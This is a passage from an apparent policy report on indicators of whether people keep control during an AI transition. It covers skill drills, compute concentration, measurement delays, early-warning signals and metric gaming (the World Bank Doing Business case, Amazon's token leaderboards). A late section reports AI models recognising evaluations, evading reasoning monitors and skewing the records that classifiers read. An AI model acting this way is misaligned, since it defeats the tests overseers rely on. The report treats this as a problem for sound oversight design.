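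Drills can cover the longer interruptions that outage logs miss. A hospital might withdraw an AI scheduling system for one shift, then for three days, with rules for ending the drill if patients are at risk. It would record how long staff took to complete the first case by hand, what share of the normal workload they managed and which tasks nobody knew how to do. The three-day drill is useful because overtime and postponed work can hide a shortage of capacity for a single shift. Warning staff in advance makes a drill safer but also lets managers call in their most experienced people, so at least some drills should be unannounced.

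Regulators need figures they can compare across organisations. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, proposes indicators of how critical AI services are to a firm, how concentrated their supply is and how easily the firm could replace them.

| What it covers | Some of the proposed indicators | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; the number of critical applications from outside suppliers | How long the firm could operate without each one |
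| Concentration | The number of critical services that depend on one supplier or on closely connected suppliers | Whether many firms plan to fall back on the same second supplier |
| Substitutability | The cost and time of switching; the number of competitive suppliers | Whether staff could do the work without any AI |

A service counts as critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. Authorities that ask which services are critical mostly rely on firms' own answers. In a 2024 survey cited by the Board, British financial firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses they got from outside suppliers as highly material. A firm that has never worked without a system may not know how much depends on it, so a drill without the system would be a good check on the register.

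Indicators of substitutability are the least like a test of whether people can work without AI. A bank that can switch AI suppliers within a day copes well if one supplier fails, but it has no protection if a fault or a court order affects all of them, or if its country decides to stop using AI for lending. The Board found little evidence that authorities evaluate substitutability in any depth. Fewer than half of the authorities it surveyed collect data on AI every year, and none collect it more often.

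### Choosing which skills to keep

Some lost skills don't matter. Most people can't do long division quickly or shoe a horse, and this doesn't make them less free. Testing every skill that AI takes over would be expensive and would make many harmless changes look like a loss of choice.

One way to choose which skills to keep in practice is to compare how long each skill would take to rebuild with how long an organisation or a society could do without the task. If rebuilding the skill would take longer, somebody has to keep practising it. The entries below are rough guesses, which the people who run each service should replace with their own.

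| Task | Tolerable interruption | Time to rebuild the skill | Keep and test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a water plant by hand | A day | Years | Yes |
| Finding faults in a payment system | Hours | Years | Yes |
| Finding adenomas | Weeks | Years | Yes |
| Formatting the minutes of a meeting | Months | Days | No |

The comparison misses skills that people need to supervise AI. Anthropic expects that remembering the exact form of programming commands will matter less, while debugging, reading code and understanding basic programming concepts will matter more, because people need these skills to check what AI has written. A company could accept a decline in memory for commands and test the skills needed for checking.

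It also misses skills that other skills depend on. A calculator can do fractions, but Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never understands them can't go on to algebra. A school should therefore test fractions without AI, even though an accountant may never need to do them by hand.

Only some people need to keep a given skill. If a town's water plant needs two operators on every shift, the town might need twelve people who can run it by hand. The indicator for such a task should compare the number of people who passed a recent test with the number needed. An average over all staff would be misleading, because it would fall whenever the town hired someone who doesn't need the skill, such as an accountant.

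Suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy by 8 percentage points when it is on, as in the pooled trials, and lowers it by 6 when it is off, as in Poland. A centre then finds more adenomas overall than it would without AI, as long as it uses AI in more than 43% of examinations (6/14). Most centres that adopt AI could easily use it that often, so an average loss of unaided skill isn't in itself a reason to avoid AI.

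The reason to preserve doctors' ability to find adenomas without AI is that AI may turn out not to help. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried it for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of patients when using AI and 41.8% when not, a difference that could be due to chance. The unit then stopped using AI, which was easy because its doctors had worked without it until three months earlier. A unit whose doctors had all trained with AI would have no unaided results for comparison and might have nobody who could work without it.

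## Allowing for the delay between a change and its measurement

The Stanford unit that stopped using AI for colonoscopy had its own results within three months. Other hospitals waited much longer for evidence on how well doctors perform without AI. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell in late 2021 or early 2022, but the study did not appear until 2025. An indicator always describes the past, so its users need to know how old the figure is and how much has probably changed since.

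### Four delays

Suppose a town's water company stops training operators to run its plant by hand in January 2027.

1. **From cause to effect.** The number of capable operators first falls in March 2028, when one retires.
2. **From effect to data.** The company's yearly test records the fall in December 2028.
3. **From data to publication.** The council receives the results in April 2029.
4. **From publication to action.** The council pays for new trainees in January 2030.

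The trainees then need another year or more to qualify. A remedy also takes time to have an effect, so the first delay occurs twice, once for the damage and once for the repair.

The table gives typical delays for the five indicators. Most entries are rough estimates that a builder should replace with local figures, but the publication delays come mainly from actual release dates.

| Indicator | Cause to effect | Effect to data | Data to publication | Publication to action |
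|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent frontier developers | Months, since a developer that loses its compute can fall behind slowly | Days to months, until the next model release | Days | A year or more for a competition case |
| Concentration of compute | One to three years from contract to working chips | Up to three months, for quarterly accounts | 3–8 months | Months for an export rule, years for a new data centre |
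| State capacity and democracy | Months to years | Up to a year, or until the next election for election ratings | About 2.5 months for V-Dem | Often until the next election |
| Delegated decisions | Days to weeks after a change in permissions | Days for EU content moderation, up to two years for the British finance survey | Weeks to months | Weeks inside a company, years for a law |
| Unassisted tests | Months if people stop practising, years if recruits never learn | Up to a year between tests | Weeks inside a company, about three years for the Polish study | Years, if people need training |

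Some data record a change before it happens. Epoch AI mostly counts chips as owned once their maker books the revenue, which can happen when the chips reach a company that assembles servers. The final owner may need weeks or months more to get them running.

### How far out of date a figure is

For a quantity that grows by a steady factor g each year, the correction for a figure that is t months old is:

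current value ≈ published value × g^(t/12)

On 9 September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of developers' compute in December 2025, a little over eight months earlier. OpenAI's compute had roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. If that pace continued, OpenAI had about 4.5 million H100-equivalents on publication day, which is 4^(8.3/12), or about 2.6, times the published 1.74 million. That is more than twice the top of Epoch's 90% range, which covers uncertainty about December but not growth since then.

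The error grows until the next release. If Epoch took as long to produce its next estimates, the December 2025 figure would be 20 months old when they appeared, and too low by a factor of about 10.

The growth rate is itself a guess. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If a dollar still bought the same amount of compute, the September correction would be 2.1 and the corrected figure 3.7 million. An update should therefore give a range of about 3.7 to 4.5 million and state both assumptions.

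Shares go out of date more slowly than amounts. If OpenAI's compute quadruples in a year while the world's triples, its share grows by a third over the year and by about 22% in the first eight months. In those eight months, a share of 11% would become 13%. The HHI squares each share, so OpenAI's contribution to the world HHI would rise by about 49% over the same period.

Democracy scores usually change slowly enough for a simple addition:

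current score ≈ published score + yearly change × t/12

V-Dem's *Democracy Reports* appear every March, with scores for the previous 31 December. *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies* (University of Gothenburg, 2026) announced the latest report on 17 March. Until then, the newest American score on the Liberal Democracy Index was 0.75, for the end of 2024. The score for the end of 2025 was 0.57, so readers had been relying on a figure 0.18 too high.

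If the decline had continued at the same speed, the new score would have been about 0.04 too high on the day it appeared. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for that score, so its uncertainty matters more than 11 weeks of delay. Just before the March 2027 release, the same calculation gives an error of 0.22, and delay matters far more than uncertainty. But only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 followed a larger one-year fall than this one, so a year-old score is good enough for most countries.

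Election ratings can take longer, because V-Dem updates them only in election years. If officials had begun to undermine election administration in January 2025, experts could not have rated the result until after the November 2026 midterms. V-Dem would publish those ratings in March 2027, 26 months after the change began. The index would also show the whole fall in 2026, so researchers might look for its cause in the wrong year.

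### Setting a warning level

An organisation that waits for an indicator to reach its critical level will act too late, because the indicator keeps moving during the delays. The warning level should therefore be:

warning level = critical level − expected change per year × total delay in years

Suppose the town needs at least 12 people who can run the water plant by hand, and loses two a year. Testing takes up to a year, reporting and budgeting take six months, and recruiting and training take 18 months, for a total of up to three years. The expected change is −2 a year, so the warning level is 12 − (−2 × 3), or 18. If the council waits until the reported number reaches 12, the plant could be down to six before the first trainee qualifies.

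For a quantity that grows by a percentage, the analyst divides the threshold by the growth expected during the delay, instead of subtracting. Suppose a government wants to act before two developers use 40% of the world's compute, their share grows by a third each year, and the delays total two years. The warning level is 40 / (4/3)², or 22.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% at the end of 2025 by Epoch's median estimates, so at that growth rate their share would be about 24% in December 2026, above the warning level.

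Cutting the delay lowers the warning level. If the town tested its operators every three months instead of every year, it would save nine months and could wait to act until it had 16 or 17 operators. The remedy often takes the longest. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) summarises a study by Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, which used a fishery model to ask how late managers could act and still prevent a collapse. If managers could quickly change the cause, such as fishing pressure, they could wait until the shift had begun. If they could change it only gradually, for example by restoring shoreline habitat, they had to act much earlier. Similarly, a ministry that needs to train plant operators has to act earlier than one that only needs to cancel a chatbot subscription, which can be done in a day.

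The town can work out its critical level from the shift roster, but nobody has a comparable figure for how far a legislature's checks can weaken before voters lose the ability to restore them. If the plant's critical level could be anywhere from 10 to 14, the warning level could be anywhere from 16 to 20. Choosing 20 may mean paying for trainees the town doesn't need, while 16 could leave it with 10 operators when it needs 14. A drill could narrow the range by showing how many people a full week of manual operation takes.

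When the critical level is completely unknown, the formula still gives the safety margin, which is six operators here. The council can't use the formula to decide when to act, so it has to choose a minimum it is willing to defend and revise that minimum as evidence comes in.

### Indicators that move earlier

A leading indicator changes before the loss it is used to predict, a coincident indicator changes at the same time, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. The label depends on which loss the analyst is studying. The share of delegated decisions is a coincident indicator of how much people decide, but a leading indicator of any loss of skill through lack of practice.

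| Loss | Leading | Coincident | Lagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies control most compute | Signed data-centre contracts, chip orders | Chips in operation, by user | Higher prices and refusals of service |
| Staff can't work without AI | Training places, hiring for fallback roles, delegated decisions | Unassisted test scores | Time to recover from a real outage |
| Customers have fewer independent developers to choose from | End dates of developers' compute contracts | Number of developers within a set lag of the frontier | Failed attempts to switch supplier |
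| Voters can't change their government's course | Laws and appointments that weaken checks | Legislature's use of its checks | Election ratings |

A coincident indicator that takes a year to publish is no more useful than a lagging one to someone who has to act on it. OpenAI's spending commitment, for instance, gave outsiders some idea of how much compute it would have at the end of 2026, long before anyone could estimate the chips in use.

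Leading indicators show change earlier but with less certainty, because companies sometimes cancel planned data centres and trainees sometimes drop out. If only six of every ten trainees have qualified in the past, ten new training places should count as six future operators. The people who build the indicators should record how often each leading indicator correctly predicted the later change, and drop those that rarely do.

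### Declines that look alike until late

A chart of automation looks the same whether a town has 14 operators who can still run its water plant by hand or only three, and the difference appears only when the controls fail.

Democracy scores have a similar problem. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found that 48% of substantial declines in democracy since 1900 were later reversed. Of the reversed declines that began in democracies, 39 out of 44 turned around only after democracy had broken down. So a country's fall from democracy into autocracy doesn't show that the loss is permanent. Turnarounds came about five years after the decline started, on average, so for several years a country that would recover could look much like one that wouldn't.

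These figures are encouraging, since 93% of the turnarounds restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy. But they come from a period when governments needed people's labour and cooperation. If AI reduces that need, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the historical rate may overstate the chance of recovery during an AI transition. Evidence about the means to reverse a decline, such as trained staff and contracts that a new government can end, is more useful here than the shape of the decline.

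### Warning signals before tipping points

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for statistical signs that a system is nearing a tipping point, where a small further change causes a large shift that is hard to undo. Their main idea is critical slowing down, which means that a system should recover more slowly from small disturbances as it loses stability. Similarly, a ball pushed away from the bottom of a bowl takes longer to return if the bowl is shallow.

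In a simple model, a fraction φ of each disturbance remains a month later. The correlation between one month's value and the next month's (the lag-1 autocorrelation) is then φ, and the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²). If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance nearly quadruples. Analysts therefore look for rising autocorrelation and variance, which they can calculate without knowing the critical level.

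Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, reviewed 229 empirical studies and found that 67.8% reported positive results and only 3.4% negative ones. They advise caution in interpreting these figures, because journals favour positive results and most researchers already knew that a tipping point had occurred.

Testing a warning sign only on known collapses can make it look more reliable than it is. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations whose conditions never worsened, then selected 266 that had collapsed by chance. These showed the supposed warning signs, rising variance and autocorrelation, more often than populations simulated under the same conditions but selected whether or not they collapsed. An analyst who studied only governments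 that had lost control of an AI system could overrate an indicator in the same way.

Early warning signals have performed worse in tests that include survivors. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five honeybee colonies that collapsed with five that survived, using temperatures recorded every 20 minutes. It scored each signal on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. A fall in average temperature scored highest, at 0.66, though ten colonies are too few for a firm ranking. In the paper's simulations, a year of data produced no lasting significant signal, and even frequent measurements took about four years to produce one.

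*Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic problem that warning signals can appear without a tipping point. In a simple model of an Atlantic ocean current, autocorrelation and variance rose significantly both when a strong feedback led to a tipping point and when a weak feedback led to a smooth, reversible change. These signals also don't measure the distance to a tipping point, so they can't supply the critical level missing from the warning formula.

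The absence of a warning signal isn't reassuring either. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows that variation from the stable parts of a system can hide a signal until very late. In the paper's model, the variance of the failing part grows in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the remaining distance to the tipping point. If analysts measure only that part, they see a 50% rise in variance when 44% of the distance remains. If that part initially contributes only a tenth of the variance they measure, they don't see a 50% rise until less than 3% of the distance remains. A national average that mixes one failing ministry with nine stable ones could hide the failure in this way. *On the robustness of Early Warning Indicators* (Christiansen and Yang, 2026) found that some indicators in climate simulations changed significantly only after the tipping point.

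*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports a better result using students' scores in maths practice. Nearly 78% of the students with early signals later moved to a markedly different level of performance. But the signals didn't show whether a student would get better or worse.

For retained choice, these methods work much better with frequent records, such as daily backlogs, than with annual indices, which give only ten points in a decade. Drills avoid part of the difficulty because the start of the disturbance is known. If a hospital takes five days to recover from a three-day withdrawal of AI one year and nine days to recover from the same drill the next, managers have direct evidence that recovery has slowed and don't need to infer it from variance.

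### The price of an early alarm

A warning system can catch almost every loss by sounding nearly all the time. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested warning signals on plankton records from nine lakes and found that most did no better than chance. One machine-learning model, used without tuning for each lake, correctly flagged 92% of the monthly records that were heading for a critical transition but cleared only 20% of the others. With its training data scaled differently, it flagged 12% of the first group and cleared 77% of the second.

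The study had 44 records that were heading for a transition and 242 that weren't. At the monthly rates, the more sensitive version would catch about 40 of the 44 and raise about 194 false alarms. Only 17% of its alarms would be correct, hardly better than the 15% an analyst would get by flagging every record. Reports that give a detection rate should also give the false alarm rate.

Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms but delays real ones. If a monthly indicator has a 10% chance of a false alarm each month, and the months are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.1%. Requiring three in a row adds a delay of two months. For an annual index, waiting for a second bad score adds a year. In practice, months are rarely independent, since a temporary problem can last all season, so the reduction in false alarms is usually smaller.

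Whether a false alarm matters depends on how people respond to it. If 17% of alarms are correct, a response is worthwhile when the loss it would prevent is more than about six times the loss it causes. A drill easily meets that condition in many services, while shutting down a useful AI system may not. The water town could therefore run a manual drill when it has 20 operators left, start training replacements at 18, and stop further automation of the plant at 14.

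## Detecting and limiting gaming

Suppose a town council promises to halt further automation of its water plant once only 14 people can run it by hand. The count may have been accurate for years while nobody acted on it, but the company that wants to automate the plant now has a reason to report 15. The company could lie, ask for an easier test, or coach a clerk who would pass the test but be useless in a real failure.

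### The laws of Goodhart and Campbell

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, made this point about money in 1975. Central banks had noticed that the amount of money in circulation moved with the wider economy, so they set targets for it, and the relationship broke down. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The better-known version, about measures that become targets, is a later paraphrase. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* describes evidence for Goodhart's claim from several developed economies, in each of which the measure of money that the authorities targeted behaved differently from the measures they left alone.

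The psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law predicts that the town's count of operators will stop showing who can run the plant. Under Campbell's law, the plant may also become harder to run by hand, for example because trainers prepare people for the test instead of letting them practise.

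### Four ways an indicator fails

An indicator can fail under pressure even if nobody cheats. *Embedded Agency* explains the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

Selection on noise happens when someone picks the best scores and forgets that luck helped produce them. Suppose hospitals' unaided detection rates average 25%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and each hospital is tested on about 120 patients, which adds random error of about 4 points. The best estimate of a hospital's true rate is then:

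true rate ≈ average + [3² / (3² + 4²)] × (score − average)

A hospital that scores 35% probably has a true rate of about 28.6%, so a ministry that copies its training programme will probably get a rate below 35%, even though everyone was honest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the damage depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are normally distributed, hospitals with higher scores are still better on average. But if huge errors are more common than huge differences in skill, the hospitals with the very highest scores can be worse than those just below them.

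Breakdown at extremes means that a relationship holds over the usual range and fails outside it. For example, a country might have compute equal to a million H100 chips, when training a frontier model takes at least 200,000. Splitting the compute equally among five companies instead of one lowers the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from 10,000 to 2,000 and creates five possible developers. Splitting it equally among ten improves the index further, to 1,000, but leaves no company able to train a frontier model.

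If an organisation changes something that merely accompanies a good result, it may not get that result. Suppose a bank's best departments overrule AI in 8% of cases and its worst in 2%, because the best have more knowledgeable staff. The bank orders every department to reach 8%. Staff who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones pick the extra cases at random. If the AI is right 95% of the time, overruling it in 60 more cases per 1,000 will correct about three errors and create about 57. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI training. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, but a system that selects for length can end up with answers that are longer but no better.

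By "gaming", most people mean deliberate manipulation. For example, a dominant company could register two subsidiaries as independent developers, each with its own brand, and raise the published count from five to seven.

These failures need different remedies. A formula like the one above corrects for noise, and a small trial can show whether ordering people to overrule AI more often improves their decisions. *Embedded Agency* describes breakdown at extremes as harder to anticipate, so a target should stay within the range the evidence covers. None of these remedies stops a manipulator, who can study them and adapt.

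### How the World Bank lost an index

The World Bank's annual Doing Business report ranked 190 countries by how easy it was to do business there. Its staff turned about 490,000 data points a year into 41 indicators. Governments were supposed to care about the rankings, since the World Bank (2020) meant the indicators to help countries "generate reform momentum".

China fell from 78th place to 85th in the draft of the 2018 edition. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by the law firm WilmerHale for the Bank's board, reconstructs the Bank's response. Chinese officials had been complaining about their rank for months, and the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital. In October 2017, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to recalculate China's rank with Hong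 Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled that out for political reasons. Using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores didn't work either, because the same rule would have raised rival countries.

A small group then looked for answers that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" to other data. They changed three answers, on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, which returned it to 78th place.

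Two years later, Jordan led the draft list of countries that had improved most. According to the investigators, Simeon Djankov, a director at the Bank, told staff to find a way to remove it from first place. The staff checked Jordan's data, found them correct, and raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. They also changed the United Arab Emirates' data because it had a similar tax system, but its rank stayed the same. Djankov doubted Azerbaijan's reforms and had some of them left out, which lowered its score by nearly two points. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that, with correct data, Saudi Arabia would not have come first and Azerbaijan would have been among the top ten improvers.

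The investigators found that Georgieva and Kim's aides had applied pressure over China, but found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. They concluded that the Saudi change was probably a reward for a country that was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on topics the report scored. Georgieva disagreed with the findings, according to AP (2021). Djankov denied any role in the Chinese revision and said the decision on Azerbaijan was correct.

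Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020. The Bank paused the report that August, published corrections in December and ended the series on 16 September 2021. The World Bank (2021) said it based the decision on the reviews, the audits and the lawyers' investigation, and called trust in its research "vital".

The ranking made manipulation easier, because so many countries had similar scores that less than one point made a difference of seven places. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls warning how easily someone could manipulate the rankings. Publishing scores with their margins of error, and no ranks, would have left less to gain from so small a change.

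The World Bank's formal checks didn't stop irregular changes to the data in its Doing Business report. The Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), reports that 9 of the 15 staff interviewed described pressure to manipulate data, and 8 said they had done so. Five of the nine irregular changes passed a review with three layers of approval.

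According to the audit, staff made 112 changes over three editions after the draft had gone round the Bank for comment. Only the nine irregular changes lacked an adequate written reason. Checking 20 of the 112 at random would have given an auditor an 84% chance of including at least one of the nine, whereas asking for every change that lacked an adequate reason would have found them all. Staff who knew about such a check would soon write plausible reasons, so it should supplement random checks, not replace them.

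### How Amazon staff climbed a leaderboard

The distortion at Amazon came from the people being measured. The Financial Times first reported it on 12 May 2026, in *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and had begun tracking employees' token consumption on internal leaderboards. Some employees told the newspaper that colleagues were inflating their totals by running unnecessary tasks with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents.

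Amazon told staff that token statistics would play no part in performance evaluations, but several believed that managers were watching the figures anyway. Telling employees that a number carries no consequences is evidently not enough if they can see that their managers have access to it. Fortune (2026) mentions reports of similar behaviour at Microsoft and Meta.

In late May, Amazon closed a leaderboard called KiroRank. It officially said the board had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but several employees told 404 Media that it was closed because it was easy to cheat and encouraged waste. Some admitted cheating, including one whose managers had complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* quotes a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, asking staff not to use AI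 "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon told Lichtenberg (2026, *‘We may be flying blind’*) that KiroRank had been a trial version that only some employees used. None of the reports shows how many people cheated or by how much.

Amazon kept the measure. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) calls token counts and adoption rates "deeply flawed" but says that they correlate well with the results that matter. Both claims can be true, because teams that deliver more may use more AI, while an order to use more AI produces pointless agents. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Terkowitz advises managers to compare their heaviest and lightest AI users and ask whether the heaviest users' output is rising in line with their use. This check is sensible if managers judge output by what customers receive, but if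 they count lines of code, pointless agents can produce those too.

Pointless activity would also distort the share of delegated decisions. Suppose a team has ten decisions to make each day and leaves four to AI. Somebody then sets an agent to sort old emails, which adds 90 trivial decisions a day. AI's share rises from 40% to 94%, although people still make the same six decisions. Publishing the number of decisions people make alongside the share would expose the inflation.

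### Who would want to move each indicator

Each of the five indicators has somebody who would gain from moving it.

| Indicator | Who might want to move it | How | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent frontier developers | A dominant company facing a competition case | Present subsidiaries as separate developers | Shared owners, staff, compute or model weights |
| Concentration of compute | An owner close to a legal limit | Move data centres into joint ventures or long leases | Contracts showing who decides what the chips run |
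| State capacity and democracy | A government seeking investment or prestige | Pass laws it won't enforce, or lobby the index's producers | Records of enforcement, and a log of late changes to scores |
| Delegated decisions | A company that must keep people in control | Have staff sign decisions they haven't examined | Planted errors |
| Unassisted tests | Managers who need a pass to keep a licence | Rehearse one drill, or put the best people on that shift | An unfamiliar fault on an ordinary day |

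Joint ventures can lower a concentration index without changing who is in charge. A company with 40% of a country's compute contributes 1,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If it moves half of that compute into two joint ventures of equal size, a dataset that treats them as separate owners records shares of 20%, 10% and 10%, which contribute only 600 points. The company may still have the right to decide what every chip runs. Assigning compute to whoever holds that right fixes the problem, but it requires reading contracts as well as ownership records.

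Developers can also avoid a reporting threshold by splitting up a training run. Suppose they have to report any run above 10²⁶ operations. A developer could stop at 0.9 × 10²⁶, save the model, and continue training it for another 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations registered as a new project. The finished model would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and the regulator would have received no report. Counting all the training that went into a model toward the threshold, including work by affiliates, prevents this.

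A regulator can also check whether runs cluster just below the threshold. If each of 14 runs near the threshold were equally likely to fall on either side, 12 or more would fall below it by chance only about once in 150 times. But a run below the threshold isn't suspicious by itself. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it.

Developers can also influence benchmark scores, and therefore whether they count as frontier developers. Lichtenberg describes research by Amazon scientists who found that server settings, such as time limits and network speed, can change an agent's score by 5 to 10 percentage points with no change in the model. On a single test, that could move a developer across a five-point cut-off. An independent tester should therefore run every model under the same conditions. Amazon sells access to several companies' models,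 so it has an interest in showing that their published scores are fragile, but anyone can check the finding by changing the settings.

A company may want an indicator to look high to one audience and low to another. A bank might tell investors that AI handles 90% of its loan decisions and tell its regulator that people approve every loan. Both statements can be true if employees sign whatever the AI proposes. An analyst who sees both statements can test for this by planting errors in the AI's loan proposals and checking whether employees catch them.

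Rehearsal can inflate scores on unassisted tests. A plant crew that has practised one pump failure 20 times may fix it in 15 minutes but need two hours for a slightly different fault. The gap between a familiar and an unfamiliar drill of similar difficulty is a useful measure of how much the crew has trained for the test alone. Participants can also secretly use an AI assistant on a phone. Some may do badly on purpose because they want the AI system back, so a low score may understate their ability.

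### When AI systems distort the data

Researchers increasingly use AI models to sort the records behind an indicator, as Anthropic does to decide whether the user or Claude made each choice in a coding session. Updating the classifier can change the indicator even when the true share of decisions made by AI stays the same. If AI makes half of all decisions and the old classifier misses a tenth of those, the published share is 45%. An improved version that misses a twentieth gives 47.5%. To separate changes in the classifier from changes in who decides, analysts should keep a fixed sample of old records and run every new classifier on it.

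The system under study may also write the records. A coding agent that ends its summaries with "as you requested" could lead a classifier to credit the user with choices the agent made. Training on user ratings could favour the phrase without anyone intending it, just because people like reading it. Comparing the summaries with the user's messages would catch many of these errors.

A model that can tell a test from real use poses a harder problem. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left deliberate manipulation out of its experiments because the models of the time weren't capable of it, and warned that later ones might be. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading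 monitors that read its reasoning. These results weaken the evidence from any test the model can recognise, though they don't establish that it behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it.

Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 8% of real cases and unrecognised tests, but in only 2% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 70% of tests, the measured rate is 3.8%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 2.3%, even though the successor is just as harmful in real use.

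Tests that use planted errors carry a similar risk. An AI assistant that helps reviewers check cases could recognise and flag the planted ones but miss genuine mistakes. Testers can reduce the risk by building cases from real records and changing only the decisive detail. They can also check whether a separate model can tell planted cases from ordinary ones. If it picks them out much more often than chance, the test needs new cases. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the cases are sound, because the system under test may be better at spotting them.

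### What the defences cost

Unannounced tests make it harder for a company to follow the rules only when it expects an inspector. If a company falls short of its staffing rule on one day in five, an inspector who visits on one random day has a 20% chance of detecting it, and one who visits on ten random days has an 89% chance. If the visits are announced, the chance is close to zero. Unannounced tests disrupt work, and in a hospital or a power station they carry some risk to the public. Inspectors also need to keep the date secret from managers they may know well.

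Independent access to data lets outsiders repeat the calculation. Machen and colleagues recommended that the World Bank consider giving outside researchers the data behind Doing Business each year, and that it keep draft rankings within the team until they were final. For AI, the data may include private conversations or commercial contracts. Researchers can analyze this data on a secure system and take away only totals, but the company often decides who gets access, and a researcher who hopes to return may soften a critical finding. A public body should decide who gets access.

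Audits help if the auditor can trace a number back to its source and doesn't depend on the audited organisation for future work. The World Bank's experience supports keeping a permanent log of every change, with its author, time and reason. Logging takes little effort, but investigating the entries takes skilled people, and the Bank's three layers of approval show that adding sign-offs doesn't replace that investigation.

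When there are several measures of the same thing, a manipulator has to move all of them together. A company that understates its compute would also have to hide its electricity use, spending and chip deliveries. But the measures also differ when nobody is manipulating them. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 was 32% higher when based on spending than when based on power. A threshold set above that gap would miss a company that hid a quarter of its chips, while a lower one would flag honest companies.

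Penalties have to account for the chance that cheating goes undetected. If cheating gains a company €1 million and inspectors catch one cheat in ten, a fine below €10 million leaves cheating profitable on average. Very large fines also give people who made an honest mistake a reason to hide it. Reduced penalties for early disclosure help, as long as companies can't use them to make cheating cheap.

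Protecting staff who report manipulation may help more than any of these measures. The eight World Bank employees who said they had altered data were also the ones who reported the problem, but they did so more than two and a half years after the Chinese changes. Machen and colleagues found that staff had feared for their jobs, especially those on short contracts. An indicator's producer should therefore give its analysts secure contracts and a way to report pressure to someone outside their own management. Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, and investigating them takes time.

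### Whether to keep the formula secret

Withholding an indicator's formula prevents people from targeting it precisely, but it also requires citizens to trust a number they can't check, from an institution that may itself be under pressure. Doing Business is evidence against secrecy because its manipulators worked inside the institution. A secret formula would not have hindered them and would have made their changes harder for outsiders to detect. Machen and colleagues also found that the lack of written rules made some of the changes easier to defend. Secrecy also favours anyone with contacts inside the institution, such as a government that pays it for advice.

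Another advantage of a public formula is that people can use it to improve honestly. If a town trains four more operators only to raise its score, the indicator has still served its purpose as long as they can run the plant.

The better choice is to publish the formula, the definitions and the procedure for changing them, and to withhold only what a cheat would need in advance: the test questions, the dates of drills and the sites inspectors will visit. The producer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of that material beforehand, a short code that would no longer match the material if anyone altered it, and release the material after the test. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had swapped an awkward site for an easy one. Writing new questions for every round costs money, and the new questions can be harder or easier than the old ones. Keeping a fifth of the questions secret after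 the test and reusing them the following year would show whether the score changed because of the people or the test.

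## Combining the indicators or keeping them apart

Even if nobody cheats on the water town's operator test, the town still has to decide what to conclude when it has fewer operators but more AI suppliers to choose from. A composite index combines several indicators into a single number, using a formula that sets how large a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. A dashboard shows the indicators side by side and leaves that judgement to the reader. If each indicator has to meet its own minimum level, a gain in one can't make up for a shortfall in another.

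### The steps, and the judgement in each

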